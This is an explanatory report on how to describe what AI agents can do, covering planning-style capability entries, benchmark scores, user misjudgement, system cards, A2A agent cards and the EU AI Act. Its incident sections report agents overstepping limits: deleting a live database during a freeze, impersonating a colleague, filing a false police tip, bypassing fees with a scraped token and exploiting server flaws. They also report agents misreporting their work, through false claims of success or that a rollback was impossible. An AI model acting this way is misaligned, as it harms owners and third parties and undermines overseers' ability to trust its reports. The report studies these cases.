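# Describing what AI agents can and cannot do, so that people can use them safely

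## What a capability description says

A capability description states one thing that an AI agent can bring about. It lists the conditions under which the agent can do it and the outcomes that may follow, with probabilities where someone has measured them. It helps users judge, before handing over a task, whether the agent is likely to succeed and what else might happen.

The form comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Since Fikes and Nilsson's STRIPS formalism of 1971, planning researchers have written actions as conditions and effects so that a program could reason with them. A group at Arizona State University around Siddharth Srivastava and Pulkit Verma uses this kind of notation to describe to people what a black-box agent can do. An assessor can watch such an agent's behaviour but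 cannot inspect its inner workings.

### Agents that act in sequence

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. A robot perceives with cameras and acts with motors. A software agent reads keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by writing files or sending packets. Each action changes the state, meaning the situation of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, and the agent has to choose its next action from the new state.

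In lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, a setting is sequential if the current action could affect all future ones, and episodic if it could not. Labelling photographs is episodic because a wrong label on one picture doesn't affect the next. Solving a crossword is sequential because a wrong answer can put wrong letters into the answers that cross it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that went wrong in the same way as the crossword. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, was working in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question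 to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting. It never copied the repository, and the account kept its false name. The damage came from the renaming and the misdirected message, the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), "history error accumulation" means that a small early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter in a database query, stays in the agent's working material. Later steps reuse it as if it were correct, so the final result can be consistent with itself and still wrong. In 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run, with a median gap of 67% of the run before the failure showed. A language model did the annotation, so these figures are best read as approximate. How often such errors cause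 failures is harder to determine. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates, from a manual analysis of failures on three agent benchmarks, that an agent's own earlier errors led it astray in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form), but notes that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

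A capability description has to cover both whether each step an agent takes succeeds and what state it leaves behind, including after a failure, because the next step starts from that state.

### Actions and capabilities

A primitive action is the smallest step an agent can take, such as a keystroke or a motor movement. A list of these actions is of little use to a user, though it is the obvious way to describe an agent because it is often short and somebody usually has it already. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) shows why with a small video game.

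The game resembles *The Legend of Zelda*. A character named Link moves around a grid that also holds a monster named Ganon, a key and a door. Link has to defeat Ganon and fetch the key, in either order, and then leave through the door. The agent loses if Link steps into Ganon's cell. The agent plays by pressing keys on a keyboard. W moves Link up one cell if Link already faces up and nothing blocks the way. If Link faces another direction, W only turns Link to face up. E picks up the key or defeats Ganon, whichever Link is next to and facing.

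Someone could memorise all of this and still not know whether the agent can defeat Ganon. Verma and colleagues give two reasons: keystrokes are too fine-grained, and they show only the choices open to the agent, whereas what it achieves with them depends on its planning and learning algorithms. An agent that pressed keys at random would have the same list as one that won every game. The group's experiments include a milder case, with two kinds of agent playing the same games. One searched for a way to reach whatever situation the researchers asked for, and the other followed a hand-written policy. The policy agent had the same keys but failed many of the requests because the path the researchers asked for did not fit its policy.

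"Defeat Ganon" is a capability, meaning something an agent can bring about by its own planning or learned behaviour, usually through many primitive actions. In plain English, its description is roughly that if the monster is alive in one cell and the player is in a cell next to it, the player can reach a situation in which the monster is defeated, its cell is empty, and the player is no longer beside it. The description doesn't include which keys to press. A software update can change the agent's capabilities while the keyboard stays the same, so a list of capabilities can go out of date even if the list of keys is still correct.

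The same holds for a household robot. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues point out that "make coffee" or "clean kitchen" may require planning over many primitive actions (*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, 2025). The owner could therefore have a perfect description of every motor movement and still not know whether the robot can make coffee.

### Reading an entry: the cafe robot's "pick-item"

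*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes a robot that carries plates and cans between the counter and the tables of a simulated cafe. The robot accepts three commands: `pick-item`, `place-item` and `move`. Each command requires many motor movements, which the robot works out each time based on where things are.

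The simulator stores the state of the cafe as numbers, namely the position and tilt of every object. Few users could do much with those, so the researchers translate them into predicates. A predicate is a property or relation that is either true or false in a given state. The cafe robot needs five:

- `(empty-arm)`: the robot's arm is empty
- `(has-charge)`: the battery has charge
- `(robot-at ?location)`: the robot is at a certain location
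- `(at ?location ?item)`: a certain item is at a certain location
- `(holding ?item)`: the robot is holding a certain item

A question mark marks a slot for an actual thing. Filling the slot with the red table gives `(robot-at tableRed)`, which means that the robot is at the red table. Each predicate has a small test that computes true or false from the stored numbers. The predicates are the vocabulary of the description, and the user has to understand all of them. Translating the numbers into predicates deliberately discards detail. For example, a can near the edge of the red table and a can in the middle are both described as `(at tableRed soda-can)`.

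With this vocabulary, the entry for `pick-item` takes a dozen lines. It is written in PPDDL (Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language), which researchers created for a 2004 contest between planning programs. The entry below has the same content as the one Verma and colleagues published, with comments added after the semicolons.

```
(:capability pick-item
  :parameters (?location ?item)   ; slots to fill in
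  :precondition (and              ; all four must hold
    (robot-at ?location)
    (at ?location ?item)
    (has-charge) (empty-arm))
  :effect (probabilistic          ; exactly one of these happens
    0.7 (and (holding ?item)      ; item held
             (not (empty-arm))
             (not (at ?location ?item)))
    0.2 (not (has-charge))        ; battery flat
    0.1 (and)))                   ; no change
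```

In plain English:

The robot can pick up an item at a location if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and both the robot and the item are at that location. When it tries, one of these things happens:

- With 70% probability, the robot ends up holding the item, which is no longer at the location.
- With 20% probability, the battery goes flat.
- With 10% probability, nothing changes.

The part after `:precondition` is what must be true for the capability to work, and the word `and` means that all four conditions have to hold together. The part after `:effect` lists what becomes true or false afterwards. Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, set out the rules for reading such a list. The probabilities add up to 1, so the outcomes are meant to be exhaustive, and a bare `(and)` stands for no change at all.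 Anything that an outcome leaves out keeps its old value. Applied to a soda can on the red table, the entry therefore fixes the whole state after each outcome:

| Predicate | Before | Item held (0.7) | Battery flat (0.2) | No change (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(empty-arm)` | true | false | true | true |
| `(has-charge)` | true | true | false | true |
| `(robot-at tableRed)` | true | true | true | true |
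| `(at tableRed soda-can)` | true | false | true | true |
| `(holding soda-can)` | false | true | false | false |

PPDDL also treats it as an error to apply an action whose precondition is false. If the robot already has a plate in its arm, the entry gives no prediction, rather than a probability lower than 70%.

The precondition shows that somebody has to send the robot to the table before it can pick up the item. A user who saw only the command, `pick-item (?location ?item)`, could reasonably expect the robot to go there itself, because the command takes a location. The user also learns from the entry that the robot can try again after "no change", because the precondition still holds, but not after "battery flat". Verma and colleagues list charge as a condition for moving as well, so a robot with a flat battery is stuck at the table, and none of the three command names suggests a way to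 recharge it.

Software can learn entries of this kind by giving an agent test tasks and counting the outcomes. A planning program can then use the entries to calculate how likely the agent is to complete a whole errand. The entries can also be translated into English for human readers almost mechanically.

### Side effects and what the vocabulary leaves out

A side effect, such as the flat battery, is an effect the user didn't ask for. Some are worse because they can't be undone. Younes and colleagues encode an old puzzle in which one of two packages holds a bomb, and dunking the right package in a toilet defuses it. Each dunking also has a 5% probability of clogging the toilet. The goal is a defused bomb and a working toilet, so one clog makes the goal permanently impossible. Srivastava and Verma, in *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, give a similar entry for opening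 a door in a game, in which the door opens with 95% probability, and with 5% probability the player loses the key and the game ends.

A description can include a side effect only if its vocabulary has a predicate for it. None of the cafe robot's five predicates covers spilled drinks, so a robot that spilled half of every soda would have the same entry as a careful one. The game descriptions leave out which way Link is facing, although the effects of some keystrokes depend on it. Even a predicate that sounds right can hold in cases where it shouldn't. Verma and colleagues mention a test for "block a is on block b" that checks only whether a is higher than b and directly above it, which is also true when a third block sits between them. Someone judging a description should check the list of predicates before the probabilities.

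Descriptions also come in weaker and richer forms than the `pick-item` entry. The 2023 paper includes a version without the numbers, which lists what may happen but not how often. Bramblett and colleagues go the other way. In their definition a capability has a name, an intent (what the agent is trying to make true) and a set of rules, each pairing a condition with its own probable outcomes. Conditions may contain "or". Their example is a robot vacuuming a room, under the condition that it has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger:

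- With probability 0.50, the room is clean and the battery is flat.
- With probability 0.25, the room is clean and the robot is at the charger.
- With probability 0.25, the battery is flat and the room is still dirty.

Another rule could cover a different starting situation. This matters for agents that accept a goal and work out the preliminary steps themselves. For example, a robot in the wrong room may travel to the right one before cleaning, which changes its chance of success and how much battery it uses. A single precondition like the one for `pick-item` cannot represent these differences.

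### Why a benchmark score is not a description

Most published figures about agents are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the score is usually the share of them that the agent completes. The score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose a tester gives the cafe robot 100 `pick-item` tasks and starts it at the wrong table in half of them. If it fails all of those, its expected score is 35%. If the tester starts the same robot at the right table every time, with the other conditions also met, its expected score is 70%. A user who sees only the score cannot tell which test produced it.

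Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to average success rates in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An average does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Outcome consistency, one of the twelve measures they propose, measures this difference. The tester runs each task several times, takes the success rate *p* for that task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. If two agents both have an average success rate of 50%, one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

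The consistent agent is much easier to use safely, but only for someone who knows which half of the tasks it can do. That information comes from a precondition, not from the consistency figure. Better scores therefore give users more of what they need to know, but not all of it. Scores do make it possible to put many agents on one scale without first agreeing on a vocabulary, and Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models in this way.

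The paper also criticizes success rates for counting a formatting mistake and a deleted file as equal failures. It cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper proposes separate measures for how often an agent breaks a constraint and how bad the result is. It keeps both out of its overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. Similarly, the door-opening entry gives the lost key and the end of the game their own line, which a benchmark result of "95%" would leave out.

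## How users misjudge agents, and the case for accurate descriptions

Few people who give an agent a task have a description like the `pick-item` entry. They rely instead on a mental model, their own beliefs about what the system will do, which they form from advertising, a few attempts and experience with other software. These beliefs can be wrong about anything a capability description covers.

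### Five mistakes

Some users ask an agent to do things it cannot do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched newcomers try to make slides with Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI has since merged into ChatGPT. Operator often failed to get into online presentation sites, possibly because those sites block automated visitors, and then froze without an error message. Users kept rewording their requests, as if Operator had misunderstood them, until the interviewer stepped in.

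Other users don't realize the agent can do something, so they never ask for it. One participant assumed they would have to supply the source material for a slide deck, and was surprised when the agent researched the topic on its own. Some people split a job into steps and sent only the first, which the agent treated as the whole job.

A user can also understand what an agent can do but miss a condition for doing it. To work in Google Slides, Operator needed the user to take over its browser, sign in and hand control back. Some participants thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. "You're throwing the job back at me," one complained. A capability description would list being signed in as a precondition.

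Side effects are easy to miss because an agent may do what the user asked and something else as well. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, chat access and control of a server, and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Hoping to provoke a loop, one researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch whether the file went stale. The request itself was ordinary, but Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, left them running on somebody else's server, and reported that the setup was complete.

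Finally, an update can make a correct belief false. Scheduled jobs often failed to run on the agents in *Agents of Chaos* until an upgrade on 10 February 2026 fixed the problem. An owner might have learned not to worry about a badly written scheduled job because it would probably never start, but that would have been wrong after the upgrade.

Researchers studied mistakes like these long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, called overreliance on it misuse, and neglect or underuse of it disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a navigation system when they kept trusting it after it had failed. The ship drifted off course for about 24 hours and ran aground. Paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers are a case of disuse. The mistakes people make with agents fall on both sides:

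| What the user gets wrong | Usual result | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for what the agent cannot do | Misuse | The list of capabilities |
| Does not ask for what it can do | Disuse | The list of capabilities |
| Misses a condition | Misuse, then often disuse after an unexplained failure | The precondition |
| Misses a side effect | Misuse | The effects and their probabilities |
| Relies on a belief that an update has made false | Either | The version and date of the test |

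*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse partly to people not realising they can choose between the automated and the manual way, and partly to people misjudging what each is worth. Both errors are easier to make with agents, because a text box appears to accept any job, whereas a ship's navigation system has only one. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, add that the models behind current agents handle a wide and changing range of tasks with varying competence, and that their behaviour depends on how the user words the request.

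### What 31 newcomers made of two agents

Shome and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began by reviewing 102 commercial agents for people without specialist knowledge. They sorted the advertised uses into orchestration (operating other software for the user), creation (producing documents such as slides) and insight (gathering and analysing information). In the 2026 conference version of their paper, *Why Johnny can't use agents*, 87 of the agents offered insight, 33 creation and 31 orchestration, and many offered more than one.

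The researchers then recruited 31 people in the United States. Twenty of them used generative AI daily or almost daily, but none had used an agent before. Each person spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, thinking aloud while working with Operator or with Manus, a general-purpose agent that also controls its own computer. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday with flights and lodging, preparing slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

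The researchers had checked beforehand that all three tasks were simple and doable, so their study doesn't estimate how often people ask agents for impossible things. Even on these tasks, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Most participants still finished their tasks with reasonable success and liked the agents. Their usability ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, depended heavily on the pairing of agent and task, which a newcomer choosing between agents could not have known in advance. Manus scored 90.6 for slides and Operator 69.8, but for holiday planning Operator scored 88.8 and Manus 78.0.

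High ratings didn't mean that people understood what they were using. Participants were often generous even when they hadn't completed the task, which Shome and colleagues put down partly to novelty. The interviews brought out five barriers:

- What the agents could do did not match users' mental models.
- The agents presumed trust before they had shown competence.
- They did not adapt to how closely different people wanted to be involved.
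- They produced too many messages, and they required users to put complicated preferences into words.
- They failed to recognise their own limits and errors.

A capability description most directly addresses the mismatch between agents and users' mental models. When people can't predict what a request will set off, they hesitate or labour over a perfect first message, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". A description would also help with unrecognised limits, since a user who knew that Operator couldn't get into a certain site would not wait for it to try. It would do little about the flood of messages or about an agent that doesn't ask whether the traveller wants one bed or two.

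### Why a few attempts mislead people

Shome and colleagues found that participants learned what an agent could do through trial and error, and that their understanding stayed incomplete and tied to the task at hand. One reason is that people use an agent's result on one task to judge how it will do on others, as they would with a person.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured this for chatbots in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. Software could learn to predict how people generalised, but the language models' actual successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose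 to rely on it for, because its good answers led them to trust it on questions it got wrong. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the findings about particular models are dated, but they still show that a more capable system is not necessarily easier to predict.

Dreyfuss and Raux found in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI systems by what is hard for humans. If a system fails at something a person would find easy, they conclude that it performs badly in general, which doesn't follow. One participant in the Carnegie Mellon study was puzzled when the agent seemed to take longer to remove a block of text than to create the seven other slides, because removing the text would be trivial for a human designer. An agent may use different tools for the two tasks, and each tool may work under different conditions.

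People also explain failures wrongly. When Operator froze, participants blamed the website, the security settings on their own computers or their own mistakes. Someone who accepts a wrong explanation has in effect learned a false precondition, and may avoid tasks that would have worked.

Even a user who reasons perfectly can be misled by a small sample. The cafe robot's battery goes flat in 20% of its attempts to pick something up. If the attempts are independent and start with all conditions met, someone who watches three of them has a 51% chance (0.8³) of never seeing the battery go flat. Opening a door carries a 5% risk of losing the key and ending the game, so a player has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of opening ten doors without discovering that risk.

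Long experience doesn't always help either. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the tools had cut it by about 20%. In fact the tools had slowed them down by 19%, as the technology news site The Stack reported that July. The developers could see how each task turned out, but not how long it would have taken with the tools if they had worked without them, or the reverse, so they couldn't correct their estimate from experience.

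The trial measured speed, not what the tools could do. METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested a speedup, though METR considered the new estimate unreliable because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Anyone who still plans around the 19% slowdown is probably relying on a figure that newer tools have made out of date.

### Three incidents

#### Replit, July 2025

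Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes Fast Company's account, Lemkin had been building an app with the agent for nine days, and the database held executives' contact details. Tom's Hardware quotes a message the agent wrote afterwards, in which it admitted violating explicit instructions during a freeze on changes.

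The agent then made a second error, which mattered as much to Lemkin as the first. It said that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This was false. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY and the AI Incident Database reproduce. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the posts are the first-hand account.

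A warning that the agent might change live data even during a freeze would have given Lemkin a reason to work on a copy. The larger fault was in Replit's product, which let the agent write to the app's live database while the app was still being developed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

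The false report about the rollback is different because an accurate description already existed. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin relied on the agent's report about itself, which is a problematic kind of evidence, rather than on the guide. The Stack, which was unsympathetic to Lemkin, also noted that he never published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell how clear his instructions were.

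#### Ash's email, February 2026

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash gave it a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It looked for other ways and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and approved again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash then wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's server and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

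That conversation would have changed if a description had stated that Ash could not delete any email, and that a reset would remove the mail setup from Ash's machine but leave every message on the server. The reset could therefore cause side effects but could not do what the researcher had asked for.

It would not have addressed the fact that a stranger could order the reset. Another researcher who wasn't the owner said he was short of time and got Ash to give him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. An owner who knew the agent would do this might not connect it to a mailbox, but the proper remedy is access control. OpenClaw, the software behind these agents, comes with a warning that it is not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not be able to message an agent directly. Shapira and colleagues deliberately set this condition aside because they wanted to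 find failures that can happen, not measure how often they do.

#### Claude on real websites, 2026

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour that Anthropic found in its Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

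Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them, and then found it in their records marked as spam.

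A warning that the model may fill in and send forms with invented content would have exposed the gap in the instructions. It's unclear whether anyone could have written that warning in July, because developers discover such behavior through evaluations like this one. The clearer fault was running the evaluation on live websites, where other people bear the consequences. A description for users would not have protected the police, who weren't using the agent.

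Bot Mutiny describes another case, in which an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. A state agency charged for queries to its database, and Claude avoided the fee by using a token it had taken from the agency's public dashboard. Anthropic classes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given. If the researcher had known beforehand that Claude might do this, they could have bought the data first or blocked that route. The researcher worked for the company that made the model, so general expertise with AI was evidently not enough to foresee this behaviour.

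Besides informing users, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked all the described cases in its own tests.

### The argument for descriptions

The case for giving users accurate descriptions rests on five premises:

1. People decide what to hand to an agent, and how closely to watch it, partly on the basis of what they believe it will do.
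2. Those beliefs are often wrong.
3. Correcting them by trial and error is slow, and some of the errors cannot be undone.
4. Someone can find out what the agent does, in terms that users understand, at a reasonable cost.
5. Users who receive this information will take it in and make better decisions.

If all five hold, people should have accurate descriptions before they delegate.

Bansal and colleagues support the first premise, arguing that a user who doesn't properly understand an agent's abilities and limits may over-rely on it and request a task it cannot complete. They list "What can the agent do?" as one of twelve communication challenges. They draw on experience of building agents and on earlier research, not on a measurement, but it is hard to deny that users can make this mistake.

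The second premise is true of many people in the studies above, but "often" is a guess. The Carnegie Mellon sample was small and new to agents, and the METR developers misjudged their own speed, so neither study measures how often users of current agents hold false beliefs about them.

The third premise has the best support. Rare side effects are unlikely to show up in a few attempts, and even the company that ran the test took ten weeks to notice the false police tip.

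The fourth claim is technical. It holds for the cafe robot, which has three commands and five predicates, but it is much less certain for an agent that can open any website.

The rollback at Replit counts against the fifth premise, because the quick-start guide contained the correct information, but it didn't influence the user when it mattered. Only experiments with users can settle whether a better presentation would have made the difference.

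### Objections

One objection is that agents should be safe whatever their users know. Nobody should have to read a manual to keep a coding agent from erasing a company's data, and a separate test database protects even people who read nothing. Parasuraman and Riley also gave designers and managers a share of the blame, using the term "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for how people will perform with it. The objection is right for severe and foreseeable harms, and both Replit and Anthropic acted on it.

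Safeguards don't make descriptions unnecessary. The people who build safeguards need to know what the agent may do, and Anthropic's list of prohibited actions failed because it left out something the model could do. Safeguards also change what users can expect. Replit promised a planning-only mode in which the agent can't change the code, and someone who doesn't know the mode is on will wait for changes that never come. Much of what went wrong at Carnegie Mellon was not dangerous, but people lost time or overlooked something useful, and no safety mechanism corrects that. Some actions are also harmful only in certain contexts. For example, wiping a mail setup is correct when the owner wants to start afresh.

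Confirmation prompts, which others would rely on to make the agent ask before it does anything serious, are little help to users who don't know what the action will do. Ash asked, and the researcher confirmed the reset twice without knowing its effects. Ash also asked the requester and not the owner, who stood to lose the mail software. Prompts also depend on the agent or its software to recognise that a step is serious. The agent that set up endless background programs reported success without asking whether the user wanted permanent monitoring. More prompts would add to a stream of messages that one Carnegie Mellon participant already called "non-stop spewing".

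Prompts are still worth having before irreversible steps, but they would work better if they included the relevant part of a description. Instead of "Reset the email account?", a prompt could read "This removes the mail program from this machine and does not delete the message from the server. Continue?" Someone must first establish those effects, however, and prompts don't help people discover capabilities they never thought to use.

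Agents' limits are still worth describing, although a last objection is that progress will soon remove them. Agents have improved. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), covers coding tasks where the testers had written the beginning of the model's output. The rate of destructive behaviour in these tasks fell from 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18–25% for the later Mythos Preview. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, where problems are rarer but still occur. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

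As agents improve, there is also more to describe. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos Preview, the same model that did better on the destructive-behaviour tests, found a flaw in a university's server during a scientific analysis and used it to run commands there. A weaker model would probably have got stuck and stopped. Users of more capable agents will less often ask for the impossible, but there will be more abilities for them to overlook and more unfamiliar side effects. Frequent updates will also make what users have learned outdated sooner. Entries about what an agent cannot do are likely to go out of date first, so a writer with limited time might do better to concentrate on side effects and on how the agent responds to obstacles.

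## What developers and agents themselves say about an agent's abilities

Before testing an agent, a user can read what its developer has published or ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Both take less effort than testing, but neither fully describes what the agent can and cannot do.

| Account | Conditions | Outcomes | Side effects | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card (a developer's safety report) | A few | Results of safety tests | Mostly severe harms | Rates on the developer's own tests |
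| Agent card (a file that other agents read) | How to log in | None | None | None |
| Instructions for use under the EU AI Act | Circumstances that affect accuracy | Expected accuracy | Risks to health, safety and rights | Accuracy figures |
| A language model's stated confidence | None | Success or failure | None | One figure, usually too high |
| A robot's computed self-confidence | Those in its internal model | How well the task should go | Those in its internal model | Only as good as that model |

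### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It explains what the model is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it performs across different groups of people and conditions. Their two examples were for programs that detected smiles in photos and toxic comments. Each program did one job on one input at a time, so a table of error rates came fairly close to a full description.

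System cards describe a model and the system around it, including filters, tools and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and the largest developers now usually release one with each major model. The cards mainly address whether a system is safe enough to release, which is only part of what a user needs to know.

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent, which has its own system card. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists what the card covers. OpenAI tested whether the agent follows usage policies, resists attempts to talk it out of its rules, invents facts and treats people fairly. It also tested how well the agent can help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously. The results are relevant to severe side effects and misuse. But someone who wants the agent to book a holiday also needs to know which travel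 sites it can access and how often it picks the wrong dates, and none of the listed categories covers that.

Some useful conditions come from the product's design. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying, and it works on a virtual computer whose command line has limited network access. OpenAI can state these conditions without running a test because it built them. Even so, Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not foresee which requests will lead to real-world actions, because they use the same chat window for questions and for tasks on live websites.

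### What developers disclose about 30 agents

Few agents have even this much documentation. For the Index, Staufer and colleagues collected 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found that:

- Four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- Nine had published results on capability benchmarks.
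- For 25, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests.
- For 23, there was no information about testing by third parties.

The team read public documents and wrote to the developers, but didn't test the agents. A gap in the Index therefore means the team found nothing public, but the developer may still have run tests privately. Every developer had four weeks to correct its entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

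An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found ample information about what agents could do and what they were for, but little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. Even a long list of uses leaves out most of what a capability description contains.

Nearly all the agents in the newer Index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and those models have system cards. But a model's card is a poor substitute for an agent's, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, the agent Ash could not delete an email because it had no tool for doing so, and its owner could not have learned that from the underlying model's card.

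Sometimes no single company can write the whole description of an agent. Customers of HubSpot, which sells business software, create their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use these agents, and the customers cannot inspect the model. A complete description would need HubSpot's account of the available actions and the customer's account of the data, the permissions and the events that start the agent.

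### The agent card, field by field

Software also needs descriptions of agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. An agent that uses it publishes an "agent card", a file describing the agent, at a fixed web address where other programs can read it. Six of the 30 agents in the Index support A2A, and all six are business platforms.

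According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must have these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `version` | The agent's name, a free-text summary and a version number |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Where to send messages, and in which format |
| `capabilities` | Which optional features of the protocol the agent supports |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | The kinds of data the agent accepts and returns |
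| `skills` | A list of skills, each with an identifier, a name, a free-text description and tags |

The `capabilities` field is easy to misread because it covers technical features such as push notifications. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an agent without push notifications must answer any request for them with an error. The abilities this report calls capabilities belong under `skills`, which another agent reads when it decides where to send a task.

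An entry for the cafe robot's `pick-item` command might look like this:

```
"skills": [{
  "id": "pick-item",
  "name": "Pick up an item",
  "description": "Picks up a plate or can from a table or counter.",
  "tags": ["robot", "cafe"]
}]
```

This entry is valid but omits all four preconditions, the 20% risk of a flat battery, and the 10% chance that nothing happens. Another agent could read it and send the robot to fetch a can when its arm is already holding something.

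A careful developer could put all of this into the free-text description, and an agent based on a language model could use it. But the standard doesn't require it, so when a card has no warnings, a reader can't tell whether the agent is harmless or the developer was careless. A planning program also can't use a sentence in its calculations the way it can use a probability of 0.2.

The optional fields help a little. Security schemes specify how a caller must log in, which is a precondition for using the agent. A digital signature lets the reader check who issued the card and whether anyone has altered it, but a signed card can still be wrong. The required version number may be more useful, because a reader can compare it with the version in a test report. This works only if the developer changes the number whenever the agent's behaviour changes, including after an update to the underlying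 model.

### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a capability description. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which must come with instructions for use. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions have to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and include:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy that users can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
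- known or foreseeable circumstances in which use, or foreseeable misuse, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people
- measures for human oversight
- necessary maintenance, including software updates, and any changes to performance that the provider has planned in advance

The circumstances that affect accuracy resemble the preconditions in a capability description, and the accuracy figures resemble its probabilities. The article covers fewer side effects, because it is limited to risks to health, safety or rights, and an agent can waste a day's work or wipe a mail setup without endangering any of these. The article also doesn't require separate figures for each capability, and a single accuracy figure for a whole agent would leave users with the same problem as a benchmark score.

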